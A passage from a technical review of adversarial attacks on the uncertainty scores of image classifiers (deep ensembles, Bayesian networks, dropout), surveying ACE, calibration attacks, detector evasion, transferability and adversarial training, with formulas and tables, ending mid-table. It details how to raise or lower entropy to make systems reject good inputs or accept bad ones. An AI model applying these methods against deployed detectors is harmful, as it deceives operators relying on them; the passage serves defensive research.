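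The smallest budgets are too small for an ordinary image file, which stores brightness in whole steps. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a step, so rounding would remove most of it. The attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the system has decoded the image. Rounding is less of a problem for a budget of 0.005, or 1.3 steps.

### From top probability to entropy

These ensemble results concern the top averaged probability, which can rank images differently from predictive entropy when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes and a top probability of 0.5, the entropy can be anywhere from 0.69 nats, if one other class has the rest, to 4.15 nats, if the other 999 classes share it equally. A top probability close to 1 allows only low entropy, so raising the confidence of wrong predictions far enough also lowers their entropy.

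Galil and El-Yaniv tested attacks on predictive entropy, but with Monte Carlo dropout rather than a deep ensemble. They compared a direct attack on the entropy with an indirect attack on the top probability of the same network with dropout switched off. With MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, 30 dropout runs and a budget of 0.005, the direct attack raised the AURC from 94 to 588 and the indirect one raised it to 623. They conclude that the indirect attack is usually stronger at larger budgets. The direct attack was stronger in one of their four comparisons at this budget, with VGG16 and ten runs, where it raised the AURC to 521 and the indirect attack raised it to 408.

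The indirect attack also worked when the uncertainty score was the variance between dropout runs. At a budget of 0.005, it raised the AURC for MobileNetV2 from 120 to 624, compared with 453 for a direct attack on the variance. An attacker who manipulates one network's top probability can therefore disrupt a score based on disagreement without computing that score. At a budget of 0.05, the indirect attack raised the AURC only to 445, most likely because a single long step overshoots.

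SelectiveNet, which has a separate output that learns during training when to refuse an image, was also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, with VGG16 as its main network, 0.67% of the answers it accepted were wrong before the attack. At ε = 0.005, the share rose to 7.72% when ACE targeted the refusal output and to 8.29% when it targeted the top probability.

### Attacking without the weights or the answers

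ACE also has a black-box version, in which the attacker computes the gradient on substitute networks and uses only the victim model's predicted labels. Galil and El-Yaniv tested it on an ensemble of five ResNet-50s, with two sets of substitute networks.

| Networks used for the gradient | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG | 74.6 | 182.1 | 290.8 |
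| Other ResNet-50s | 82.7 | 279.1 | 381.0 |
| The victim ensemble itself | 154.8 | 523.3 | not tested |

The AURC was 63.8 without an attack, and a random ranking would give 224. With substitutes of other designs, the attacker needed about ten times the white-box budget to do similar damage. With other ResNet-50s as substitutes, a budget of 0.005 was enough to make the ensemble's ranking worse than random. At any coverage above 45%, the error rate with these ResNet-50 substitutes was slightly higher at 0.005 than at the largest budget, 0.05 (almost 13 brightness steps).

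The main practical weakness of ACE is that step 1 requires each image's true class. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that these labels may be hard to get for a large-scale attack, and suggest taking them from a classifier more accurate than the victim's. ACE would then treat every disagreement between the two classifiers as a mistake by the victim's. When both make the same mistake, the attack would lower the victim's confidence in a wrong answer, which helps the defender.

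They also suggest that some attackers don't care whether the predictions are correct. Someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every loan approval and lower the confidence of every refusal. As in the earlier hospital example, an attacker could also lower the confidence of every prediction. This might barely change how the images rank by confidence, so the AURC could stay about the same, but a system with a fixed confidence threshold would reject far more of them.

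### Underconfidence and calibration attacks

Later studies describe much the same damage as a loss of calibration. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four attacks that keep the predicted label:

- The underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up.
- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 minus the probability of the top class.
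- The maximum miscalibration attack makes correct predictions underconfident and wrong ones overconfident. It has the same aim as ACE and also needs the true labels.
- The random confidence attack draws a target confidence for each image and moves the image towards it, so that the scores look plausible but carry little information.

The underconfidence attack also raises entropy. If the top two classes tie, neither can have more than half the probability, so the entropy is at least 0.69 nats. The 0.5-nat threshold used in earlier examples would therefore reject the image, even though the label is still correct.

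Most of the tests used Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the loss. The attacker needs no gradients but does need the output probabilities, which is more than ACE's black-box version requires. On CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack cut the average confidence of a ResNet-50 from 0.916 to 0.465 while its accuracy stayed at 88.1%. For half of the images, the attack needed no more than about 43 queries. The attacks remained highly effective at an L∞ budget of 0.05.

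Obadinma and colleagues report the damage mainly as expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence, averaged across the groups and weighted by group size. The underconfidence attack raised the ResNet-50's ECE from 0.052 to 0.540, and the maximum miscalibration attack raised it to 0.606.

However, ECE is a poor guide to the danger of overconfidence. Before the attack, a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.882 and an accuracy of 0.935. The overconfidence attack raised its average confidence to 0.974, which improved its ECE from 0.064 to 0.043. A system that refuses uncertain images would still have become less safe, because more misclassified images would pass its threshold.

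Obadinma and colleagues compared the two directions by trying to shift the confidence on CIFAR-100 images, which started at about 0.80 or 0.90, by ten percentage points each way.

| Network | Starting confidence | Average queries to lower it | Average queries to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.90 | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| Vision transformer | 0.80 | 8.8 | 55.8 |
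| Vision transformer | 0.90 | 20.0 | 883.7 |

Lowering the confidence always took fewer queries than raising it, but the probability scale explains part of the difference. Softmax maps large differences between logits to a narrow range of probabilities near 1. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the top probability, is a better measure of distance. Going from 0.80 down to 0.70 changes the log-odds by 0.54, while going up to 0.90 changes it by 0.81, which is 1.5 times as far. The ResNet-50 needed 1.5 times as many queries to raise the confidence as to lower it, so neither direction was harder on this scale.

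Lowering a probability from 0.90 to 0.80 changes its log-odds by 0.81, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 changes them by 2.40, and a probability of exactly 1 is out of reach. The transformer's figures show a much larger difference than this scale can explain, so lowering confidence does seem to be easier for that network.

In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) conclude instead that overconfidence is easier to cause than underconfidence. They compared ordinary PGD, which changes the predicted label, with an attack that lowers confidence but keeps the label correct. Their score is the gap between confidence and accuracy. PGD widens this gap by making the network wrong, even if it barely changes the confidence, so the comparison can't show which is easier to cause.

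Their attack combines two losses from the earlier discussion, the cross-entropy to the correct class G and the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution:

L = −ln p_G − λ (1/K) Σ_k ln p_k

Setting the derivative with respect to each logit to zero gives the probabilities at the minimum:

p_G = (1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ), and p_k = (λ/K) / (1 + λ) for every other class

The correct class's probability therefore exceeds that of each other class by 1/(1 + λ). A larger λ brings the prediction closer to uniform but leaves a smaller margin for keeping the label correct if the attack stops short of the minimum. Cheng and colleagues chose λ = 5. With ten classes, the minimum gives the correct class a probability of 0.25 and each of the others 0.083. The entropy is then 2.21 nats, or 96% of the maximum, and the predicted label is still correct. An attacker can thus get an ordinary image rejected for high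 entropy without causing a misclassification.

In one example, a ResNet-50 recognised an ImageNet photograph of a Samoyed with 40.1% confidence. After a change to the image within an L∞ budget of 0.03, the network still chose the right breed, but with 2.3% confidence.

The attack transferred poorly between network designs. At the same budget, when Cheng and colleagues attacked a network directly, its confidence fell below its accuracy by 0.69 for a ResNet-18, 0.72 for a MobileNet and 0.24 for a VGG19. When they gave the altered images to either of the other two networks, confidence stayed 0.02 to 0.07 above accuracy. The paper is an unfinished draft with two empty results tables, so these numbers need confirmation.

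Obadinma and colleagues similarly tested whether an attack on one model transfers to an ensemble. They computed the underconfidence attack on a vision transformer alone, then averaged the transformer's predictions with those of a ResNet-50. The pair's average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.708 with Square Attack and to 0.637 with PGD, so they conclude that an ensemble does not fully protect against the attack.

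The pair's ECE rose only to 0.091 and 0.048, but this doesn't show robustness, because its accuracy fell. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the pair's accuracy must have been at most 0.80 under Square Attack and 0.69 under PGD, compared with at least 0.89 before. The attack preserved the transformer's labels but evidently changed many of the ensemble's. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to check the labels of the whole ensemble, as ACE does in step 4.

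### Attacking the whole predictive distribution

Arce and colleagues tried to raise predictive entropy on familiar images and lower it on unfamiliar ones. They mainly attacked a Bayesian neural network, which resembles an ensemble with infinitely many members because it averages over a probability distribution of weights.

In their *point attack*, the attacker chooses a target G* for the averaged class probabilities p̄ and minimises the squared distance to it:

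J(x′) = ‖p̄(x′) − G*‖²

To raise the entropy of a digit, G* gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. The gradient is a product of two factors:

∇J = 2 (p̄ − G*)ᵀ ∇p̄

The attacker has to estimate both factors from randomly drawn weights. If the attacker used the same draws for both, the errors in the two estimates would be correlated, which would bias their product. Arce and colleagues therefore draw a separate batch for each factor, take a step against the estimated gradient, project the image back into the perturbation budget, and repeat.

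In the *distribution attack*, the attacker chooses a complete target distribution π_A for the label and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it to the prediction. For classification, this amounts to the two cross-entropy surrogates described earlier. The gradient is

−E_y [ E_w[∇p(y | x′, w)] / E_w[p(y | x′, w)] ]

where y is a label drawn from π_A and w stands for the network's weights. Independent batches don't remove the bias here, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

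The bias shrinks as the number of draws M grows, but using a huge M at every step would be slow. Arce and colleagues start with an estimate from M₀ draws and add corrections for doubling the number to 2M₀, 4M₀ and so on. The full series has no bias but is infinite, so the attack picks terms at random, rarely choosing those that need many draws. It divides each chosen term by its probability of selection, which keeps the estimate correct on average.

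If the chance of picking level ℓ is proportional to 2^(−τℓ), the expected number of draws is finite for any τ above 1. With τ = 1.5, for example, each pick takes about 2.2 M₀ draws on average.

An attack on a deep ensemble doesn't need this machinery, but the choice between the two objectives still matters.

Arce and colleagues trained the Bayesian network on MNIST, then raised its entropy on MNIST digits and lowered it on notMNIST letters, with L2 budgets of up to 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a 28 × 28 image changes each pixel by about 4.6 steps on a 0–255 brightness scale. Before the attack, entropy was mostly low for the digits and higher for the letters. At a budget of 0.5, using the point attack on the digits alone made the network nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters took stronger perturbations,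 but at 0.5 it also removed most of the difference in entropy between the two.

Both attacks raised the digits' entropy more easily than they lowered the letters'. This agrees with Obadinma and colleagues' results, but the letters' entropy may be harder to change than the digits' in either direction. Separating these effects would require attacking the same images in both directions.

The distribution attack raised the digits' entropy more than the point attack did, while the two performed similarly on letters. This is probably because the gradient of the squared distance is tiny near a confident prediction, where most digits start. Arce and colleagues make each step proportional to the gradient instead of using only its sign, so the point attack begins with tiny steps.

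Another experiment tested selective prediction on an equal mixture of digits and letters. The system classified only the images with the lowest entropy. Without an attack, it kept mainly digits and was highly accurate. After the attack, accuracy dropped sharply at every level of coverage because the kept images included many letters, which the network can only misclassify.

The network in these experiments had only two hidden layers of ten units each, and its approximate distribution over weights may be easier to fool than a better approximation. For deep ensembles, the only evidence is a plot in the supplement. Arce and colleagues treated the members as draws from a Bayesian network's weight distribution and reused the point attack with minimal changes, but they give no entropies or error rates for the ensemble attack in the text. Their work therefore shows how to raise or lower a deep ensemble's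 entropy more convincingly than it shows how far the entropy moves.

The tests in which the attacker had limited knowledge concern regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. In one task, a Bayesian network with three hidden units predicted a wine's quality from 11 chemical measurements. An attacker who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as one with full knowledge. An attacker with only a third of the training data missed the target value of 3 by an average of 0.73 at a budget of 0.5.

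In a simpler linear model, an attacker who had different data and wrong assumptions about the model could not raise the predictive variance at all. These mixed results are weak evidence about image classifiers. The linear model assumes the same amount of noise for every input, so the attacker can raise the variance only by moving the input away from the training data. A classifier's entropy also rises when an image approaches the boundary between two familiar classes, and that boundary may be close to the original image.

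### Does a detector without entropy hold up better?

A defender could replace entropy with a score that does not use the class probabilities. Fort attacked one such score, the Mahalanobis distance, on a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. In his example of a familiar image, a photograph of a crab started with a score of about 1,000, which is typical of CIFAR-100. A barely visible change raised the score to about 2,800, which is typical of the unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images. The stated ε of 0.0001 is the length of each step and does not limit the total change.

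This detector is easier to attack than entropy in one respect, because an attacker can maximise the Mahalanobis distance directly, without the surrogate loss needed to raise the entropy of a confident prediction. The squared distance of features z from a class centre μ is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), where Σ describes the spread of the features. Its gradient with respect to the features is 2Σ⁻¹(z − μ), which gets larger as the image moves away from the centre.

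The crab is only one image, and Fort measured AUROC only for the opposite attack, which makes unfamiliar images look more familiar. Under that attack, an L∞ perturbation of 1/255 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images lowered the AUROC of the relative Mahalanobis distance from 0.971 to 0.718, a much smaller loss than for the ordinary distance or the top probability. Against SVHN, however, the relative distance offered much less protection, and its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.432.

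Fort's weakest detector used CLIP to score each image by whether it matched the familiar class names better than the unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.947 to below 0.10 under attack. Nobody has shown with comparable numbers whether the relative distance would also resist false alarms on familiar images better than entropy does.

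## Why do several networks not protect one another?

The members of an ensemble are not fooled independently, and a white-box attacker has no reason to compute a perturbation on only one of them. Both facts weaken the reasonable case for an ensemble as a defence, which is that an attacker must fool every member to get a confident prediction, as the agreement bound showed, and that members from different random starts make different mistakes. Suppose a perturbation computed on one member has a 60% chance of fooling any other member. If those chances were independent, it would fool all four remaining members of a five-member ensemble only 13% of the time.

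### Transfer between networks with different random starts

Ensemble members learn the same classes from the same images, so they tend to rely on similar features. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* cites evidence that different models have similar decision boundaries. Even when each model's region of adversarial images is small, the regions can overlap, and a perturbed image in the overlap fools several models.

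*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, that differed only in their random starts and training orders, as ensemble members do. Among the perturbations that fooled the first network, the share that also fooled the second (the transfer rate) rose with the perturbation budget. The second network therefore gives less protection against larger perturbations.

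*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks. With an untargeted, iterative version of FGSM, the transfer rate between networks of the same design but different depths was close to 100% for ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks. Transfer to other designs was often much worse. Two ResNets of the same depth are more alike than two of different depths, so perturbations probably transfer at least as well between them, although the study did not isolate the effect of random initialization.

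The best evidence for the defender comes from *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), which tested whether an attacker can predict which perturbed images will transfer. The attacker's two practice networks differed only in their random weights. Among images that fooled at least one target, the two networks agreed on the outcome in 27% of cases when any wrong label counted and 14% when the attacker wanted a specific label. These percentages measure agreement between the practice networks, not how often attacks transfer. An attacker without the ensemble's weights therefore can't rely on one practice network to predict whether a particular image will transfer.

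All these studies count changed labels rather than measuring changes in entropy. A perturbation that pushes one member towards "dog" and another towards "frog" has transferred, and it has also raised the ensemble's entropy. Partial transfer is therefore enough for an entropy-raising attack. Lowering the entropy requires the members to agree on one class, and the 2020 survey cites a large study in which perturbations aimed at a specific class did not transfer between designs. An ensemble of different designs may therefore resist a transferred entropy-lowering attack fairly well. Members of an ordinary deep ensemble share one design, so the study gives little reason to expect the same resistance from them.

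### Attacking the average directly

A white-box attacker doesn't rely on transfer, because the gradient of the averaged prediction depends on every member. A simple linear model shows how much the extra members can hinder the attacker.

Let g_m be the gradient of member m's lead, meaning the logit of the attacker's chosen class minus that of its closest rival. Suppose all M gradients have length G and every pair has cosine similarity ρ, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The attacker moves the image a distance ε along the sum of the gradients, s = Σ_m g_m. Then

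‖s‖² = M G² (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

g_m · s = G² (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

Dividing g_m · s by the length of s and multiplying by ε gives the gain in every member's lead:

ε G √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

Against a single network, the gain would be εG. To get the same gain in every member, the attacker must multiply the budget by √(M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)).

| Similarity ρ | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | No limit on members |
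|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 10 | grows forever |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.19 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Even if the gradients of five members had nothing in common, the attacker would need only 2.24 times the budget needed against one network. A budget of 8/255 against the five would have about the same effect as 3.6/255 against one. The same factor applies to sign steps if the gradients' entries follow a normal distribution. In tests by Stoica and colleagues, 4/255 was enough to cut a single CIFAR-10 network's AUROC to about 0.25. If the members' gradients are at all similar, adding networks soon stops helping. Only gradients that oppose one another could block the attack completely, which is why some defenders train members to differ.

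These factors are rough because real networks are nonlinear and the ensemble's members start with different margins between the top two classes. Still, they explain why the 13% in the opening example is misleading. It was calculated as if the perturbation had to succeed by chance on each of the other four members, but the attacker can adjust all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to find a direction that works on all five.

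The attacker can also choose which class the members agree on. If the image shows a tractor, all ten CIFAR-10 classes are wrong, and confident agreement on any of them lowers the entropy. The attacker can run the attack once per class and keep the image with the lowest entropy. If the attack had a 20% chance of making all the members agree on any given class, independently of the other classes, it would succeed for at least one class 89% of the time. The true chances are surely correlated, but trying more classes can only lower the minimum entropy found or leave it unchanged.

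### Do more members help?

More members help somewhat, especially when the budget is small. In Galil and El-Yaniv's results, ten networks had a clear advantage over one at the middle budget and almost none at the largest.

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, found something similar on MNIST. They compared one dropout network with an ensemble of four, using an iterative attack with momentum that tried to change the label. At a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded on 37% of images against the single network and 26% against the ensemble. At 0.175, it succeeded on 91% against the single network and 79% against the ensemble. The ensemble therefore reduced successful attacks by about three in ten at the smaller budget, but only about one in eight at the larger.

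A result in *HyperGAN* (Ratzlaff and Li, 2019) seems much more favourable. HyperGAN is a network that turns random noise into the weights of a complete classifier, so it can produce a hundred different classifiers with very little computation. Ratzlaff and Li found that perturbations that fooled one generated classifier fooled only 50–70% of a larger group.

This figure measures only transfer from one network, because Ratzlaff and Li computed each perturbation on one generated classifier and then tested it on 500 others that had no influence on the attack. Those classifiers can therefore disagree about an image, which is why an entropy detector would flag it. If 60% of the classifiers are certain of a wrong class and the other 40% are certain of the right one, the entropy is 0.67 nats. An attacker who includes all the classifiers in the loss would try to remove that disagreement.

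In their main detection test, Ratzlaff and Li attacked whole ensembles of five and ten ordinary MNIST networks until every member was fooled, then measured the entropy of those same members. They attacked HyperGAN ensembles in the same way, but then drew a new ensemble of equal size and measured its entropy. HyperGAN's entropy was higher, as one would expect if the attacker had not studied the classifiers being measured. A deep ensemble's members are fixed, so it cannot replace them for each image. The attack also stopped once it had changed the labels, and did not try to lower the entropy.

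Ratzlaff and Li attribute HyperGAN's advantage partly to diversity, which they measured by how much the lengths of the networks' weight vectors varied. The weight vectors of ordinary networks trained from different random starts had nearly equal lengths. But Fort and colleagues had found that the weight vectors of separately trained networks point in quite different directions, which a comparison of lengths can't detect. Similar lengths are therefore weak evidence that the networks make similar predictions.

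### Is mutual information a safer score?

Even if an attack can fool the members, a defender might look for signs that they disagree. Smith and Gal (2018) gave the main argument for this, based on the hypothesis that adversarial images lie away from the natural images used in training. The training data constrains the members only weakly in those regions, so they should disagree, which raises the mutual information. Entropy also rises there, but it rises for ordinary ambiguous images too.

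They illustrated the difference by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels of two digits gives an overlay that looks like neither. Averaging their codes in an autoencoder (a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs the images from them) gives a plausible in-between digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked for the overlays and stayed roughly constant for the plausible digits.

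Smith and Gal then tested both scores on photographs of cats and dogs, using a ResNet-50 with dropout before its final layer. They measured how well each score separated adversarial images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. Under an iterative attack with a budget of 10 brightness steps, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.708 and entropy 0.069. Under a single-step attack, mutual information reached 0.529 and entropy 0.480.

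An AUROC of 0.069 means that the adversarial images nearly always had lower entropy than the others. A defender who flagged unusually low entropy would have reached 0.931 in that test, well above the 0.708 for mutual information. This would work only until the attacker noticed and stopped altering each image once its entropy looked normal. The mutual information result has the same weakness, because the attack tried only to change the label, not to keep mutual information normal.

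The result itself has not survived a check of the code. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found three errors in it:

- The network's normalisation layers were still in training mode and used averages over each batch. Clean, noisy and adversarial images went through in separate batches, so these averages could reveal which group an image belonged to.
- The code clipped the noisy images to the range 0 to 1 although their pixel values ran from 0 to 255. This erased most of the content and made the noisy images look alike, with very low mutual information.
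- The attack applied softmax to outputs that were already probabilities. This turns (0.99, 0.01) into (0.73, 0.27) and weakens the attack.

After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues found that detection was no better than chance and that mutual information had no advantage over entropy. They plotted accuracy against the share of images rejected instead of reporting AUROC, so their results can't be compared directly with the 0.708. A stronger attack first fooled the network while dropout was switched off, then lowered the network's uncertainty over 40 steps. It reduced accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector.

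An attacker can defeat mutual information in two ways. Making every member certain of the same wrong class lowers both scores at once. The attacker can also minimise the mutual information I directly. Subtracting the gradients of the members' own entropies from the gradient of the predictive entropy gives, for member m's logit for class j,

∂I/∂z_mj = (1/M) p_mj [ln(p_mj / p̄_j) − D_m]

where D_m is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average prediction to member m's prediction. A step against this gradient moves each member towards the average. For members A and B from the earlier example, it changes the logits in these proportions:

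| Member | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.090 | +0.018 | +0.072 |
| B | +0.097 | +0.016 | −0.113 |

Network A assigns a lower probability to class 1, and network B assigns a lower probability to class 3. If both networks' predictions move to their original average, the mutual information is zero but the entropy stays at 1.05 nats, as with the minimum-variance attack. A detector that uses only mutual information would accept this image, while an entropy detector would reject it. In this respect mutual information is easier to fool, because the attacker has to make the networks agree but doesn't have to make them confident.

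### Would a perfect Bayesian model be safe?

Smith and Gal attributed some of the remaining failures to dropout. They compressed MNIST into two dimensions with an autoencoder, turned points on this map back into images, and measured the dropout network's uncertainty for each. The map had "holes", regions far from any real digit where the network was still confident. For example, it confidently labelled one meaningless shape as a 2. They argued that dropout explores only the neighbourhood of one trained solution and misses others that fit the data equally well. An ensemble of dropout networks trained from different random starts filled some of the holes.

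In their other 2018 paper, Gal and Smith used the holes for an attack that searches the map for points far from the training data with low mutual information. The search requires only the network's outputs. It produced confidently classified nonsense in 76% of attempts, compared with 60% for a gradient attack, though with only 15 images. They also found that an ensemble of networks without dropout, the one that most resembles a deep ensemble, had more holes than the ensemble with dropout.

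The same paper proves that an idealised Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples. The proof covers two classes and calls a prediction confident if its probability is above 1 − ε or below ε, where ε is a tolerance such as 0.1 and not the perturbation budget. The main conditions are:

1. No training image carries both labels, and the network's output varies continuously with the image.
2. The network gives every training image its correct label with probability 1. It also recognises every change that leaves the label intact, such as shifting a digit sideways, so these variants count as training images too.
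3. Continuity guarantees a small ball around each training image in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all these balls, the mutual information must exceed the entropy of a prediction with probabilities ε and 1 − ε, which is 0.325 nats for ε = 0.1.

It follows that no image is classified both confidently and wrongly. An image inside a ball receives the right label. Outside the balls, the mutual information exceeds 0.325 nats and the entropy is at least as large, so the prediction cannot be confident.

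The theorem depends mostly on condition 3, which assumes that the network is uncertain wherever it ought to be. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that such a network exists. The theorem also does not cover attacks that raise entropy. The balls may be tiny, and if a perturbation pushes a familiar image out of its ball, the network rejects the image, which their definition does not count as an adversarial example.

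To see how close a real network comes, Gal and Smith tested Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a computationally demanding method for sampling weights that researchers regard as the gold standard, on artificial digits. With perturbations of up to 0.1, the attack changed the label of 14% of images, slightly more than the 10% for random noise of the same size. At 0.2, the attack changed 32% and noise changed 23%. An ordinary network failed on 52% of the attacked images at 0.1 and 97% at 0.2. However, the attacker drew only one new set of weights for each gradient, which gives a very noisy estimate of the averaged prediction's gradient.

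Feng and colleagues attacked an HMC network that averaged predictions over 100 sets of weights, using gradients from ten sets drawn at each of 40 steps. On real MNIST digits, with a larger budget of 0.3, the attack reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 0.6%. This is further evidence against relying on ensemble size, although networks sampled by HMC are not separately trained members.

Feng and colleagues also re-ran earlier work that had reported 97% accuracy for an HMC network under 40-step PGD. The corrected figure was 2.2%. The original attack had averaged the gradients of separate networks, and many of those gradients were zero because the logits were so large. They recommend using the loss of the averaged prediction instead of the average of the networks' losses. This attack tries to change the label by raising the loss. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher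 than the average of the networks' losses, so raising the first to a given level guarantees that the second is at least as high, but not the reverse. For an attack that lowers entropy, averaging the networks' losses is safer, as explained earlier.

Feng and colleagues' test on unfamiliar images is the most relevant to entropy. They mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, perturbed only the unfamiliar ones to lower their predictive entropy, and rejected the most uncertain images first. Their score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

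| Bayesian method | MNIST against FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9% → 47.2% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9% → 20.0% | 77.5% → 15.3% |
| Variational inference over weights | 83.9% → 18.0% | 79.2% → 15.3% |
| Variational inference over functions | 84.1% → 15.5% | 80.5% → 15.2% |

The two variational methods fit an approximate distribution to the network's weights or to the functions it computes. The L∞ budget was 0.3 on FashionMNIST, large enough to be visible, and 8/255 on SVHN.

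These results are even worse than Feng and colleagues suggest, because the lowest possible score is 15.3%, not 12.5%. Their figure assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line. If the detector rejects every familiar image first, the accuracy after rejecting a share r of the images is (½ − r)/(1 − r), a curve with an area of ½ − ½ ln 2 under it. On CIFAR-10, the attack therefore put the images in almost exactly the worst possible order. HMC did better, but its 47.2% is still slightly below the 50% expected from rejecting images at random.

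These results do not contradict the theorem, because the tested networks evidently do not meet condition 3. HMC was practical only for a network with about 100,000 parameters, so the robustness of larger ones is still unknown. Feng and colleagues did not test deep ensembles, but their results give no reason to think that a cruder average of five networks would be safer. Arce and colleagues' 2025 attacks on a small Bayesian network, described earlier, are consistent with these results.

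### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

Defending a classifier by rejecting suspicious images may also be hard in general. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a good detector of perturbed images can be converted into a good classifier of them.

His detector is a classifier that may refuse to answer, like an ensemble with an entropy threshold. It is robust on a labelled image x if it classifies x correctly and, for every perturbed copy within distance ε, either gives the right label or refuses. From this detector, one can build a classifier that never refuses:

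1. Run the detector on the possibly perturbed image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search within distance ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that image's label. If no such image exists, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 will find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the perturbed image. Any accepted image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must be right. The new classifier is therefore correct on every perturbation up to ε/2.

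The search is far too slow for practical use because it requires solving a hard optimisation problem for each rejected image. Tramèr uses the result to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector's published results implied at least 75% robust accuracy within an L2 distance of 2.9. If that were true, a slow classifier could reach 75% robust accuracy within a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had results that implied a classifier much more robust than the best available at the time. Most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The theorem does not prove these claims false, but an ordinary ensemble that reliably detected perturbed images by their entropy, without any training against attacks, would imply the same kind of breakthrough in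 robust classification.

The reduction does not directly cover images that were unfamiliar before they were perturbed. Tramèr's definition starts from an image with a correct label, and the classifier the reduction constructs recovers that label from a nearby image. A photograph of a tractor has no correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector that rejected every perturbed tractor would not yield a robust classifier of cats and trucks. His definition also counts it as a success when the detector rejects a perturbed familiar image, although an attacker who wants to cause false alarms is aiming for that rejection.

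## Which training methods and detectors have been tested as defences?

Most defences change the networks' training, while others keep the networks unchanged and replace the entropy with another score. Almost none has been tested against a long attack on the predictive entropy of a deep ensemble, so most of the evidence comes from single networks or other scores.

### Adversarial training on familiar images

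Adversarial training, the standard defence against label-changing attacks, minimises the loss on the worst perturbed copy of each training image:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} −ln p_y(x + δ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct class. At each training step, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower that maximum. The objective does not include entropy, so how well the training protects entropy depends on the image.

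For a familiar image that the network classifies correctly, a low worst-case loss limits how far an attack can raise the entropy. If the loss cannot exceed 0.1 nats anywhere within the budget, the correct class keeps a probability of at least 0.90, and with ten classes the entropy stays below 0.53 nats. Keeping the label correct limits the entropy much less. The attack by Cheng and colleagues, for example, is designed to produce a prediction with the correct label and an entropy of 2.21 nats.

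The training penalises confident mistakes on familiar images, because they give the correct class a tiny probability, which produces a large loss. The objective does not include unfamiliar images, so it does not directly prevent an attacker from lowering the entropy of predictions on them.

Ledda and colleagues argued in 2024 that adversarial training helps anyway, because it makes networks less confident. They considered two classes, A and B. Suppose an ambiguous image belongs to A with probability z, the network gives A a probability of α, and an attacker can shift that probability by β in either direction. The expected worst-case loss is

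−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1), which can be rewritten as

α − ½ = (1 − 2β)(z − ½)

For any β between 0 and ½, the trained network's probability is closer to ½ than the true one, so its entropy is higher. If z is 0.95 and β is 0.1, α is 0.86 and the entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.40 nats. Ledda and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants a low entropy has to reduce it by more.

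But the derivation covers only the images the network trained on. It shows that the entropy of familiar images rises, which forces the operator to raise the threshold. Only an experiment can show whether perturbed unfamiliar images stay above the raised threshold.

Ledda and colleagues attacked 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. They used 150 steps of PGD within an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Each was a single network, and the uncertainty score was the entropy of its prediction. The last column below gives the uncertainty span, introduced earlier, averaged over the images. Robust accuracy is the share of images the network still classifies correctly under the strongest known label-changing attack.

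| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean uncertainty span (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng2023Robust | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.37 |
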